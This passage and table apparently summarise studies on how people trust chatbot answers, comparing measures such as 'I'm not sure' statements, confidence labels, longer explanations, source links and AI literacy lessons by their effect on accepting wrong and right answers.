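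The table leaves out verification buttons, which Liao and Sundar tested only on false claims, and disclaimers, which Denecke and Gabarron did not vary separately from accuracy. It also omits instructions telling the chatbot to be truthful, because they change its answers rather than how people judge them. Arrows show the change from the comparison group. The figures for the Indian health workers combine both kinds of task.

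| Measure | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure" on half the answers | Accepted less (67% → 52%) | No loss (89% → 90%) | Moderate; split by correctness was exploratory |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Easier to tell from right answers | Easier to tell from wrong answers | Weak; simulated |
| Low-confidence label instead of high | Believed slightly less | Believed slightly less | Strong for first impressions; 5,151 people |
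| Shading on uncertain words | Accepted no less (52% → 57%) | Accepted no less (83% → 89%) | Moderate; 192 people |
| Longer explanations | Believed more | Believed more | Moderate; three sets of questions |
| Links to sources | Accepted less | Accepted more | Moderate; depends on people reading them |
| Official wording instead of neutral | Followed less (55% → 8%) | No loss (84% → 90%) | Weak; 61 trained workers, mock-ups |
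| Colleague's story instead of neutral | Followed more (55% → 94%) | Little change (84% → 86%) | Weak; same experiment |
| Short AI literacy lesson | No reduction in overreliance | Too little evidence | Weak |
| Searching the web about news | Believed more | Believed more if from low-quality sources | Strong for news; not tested on chatbot answers |
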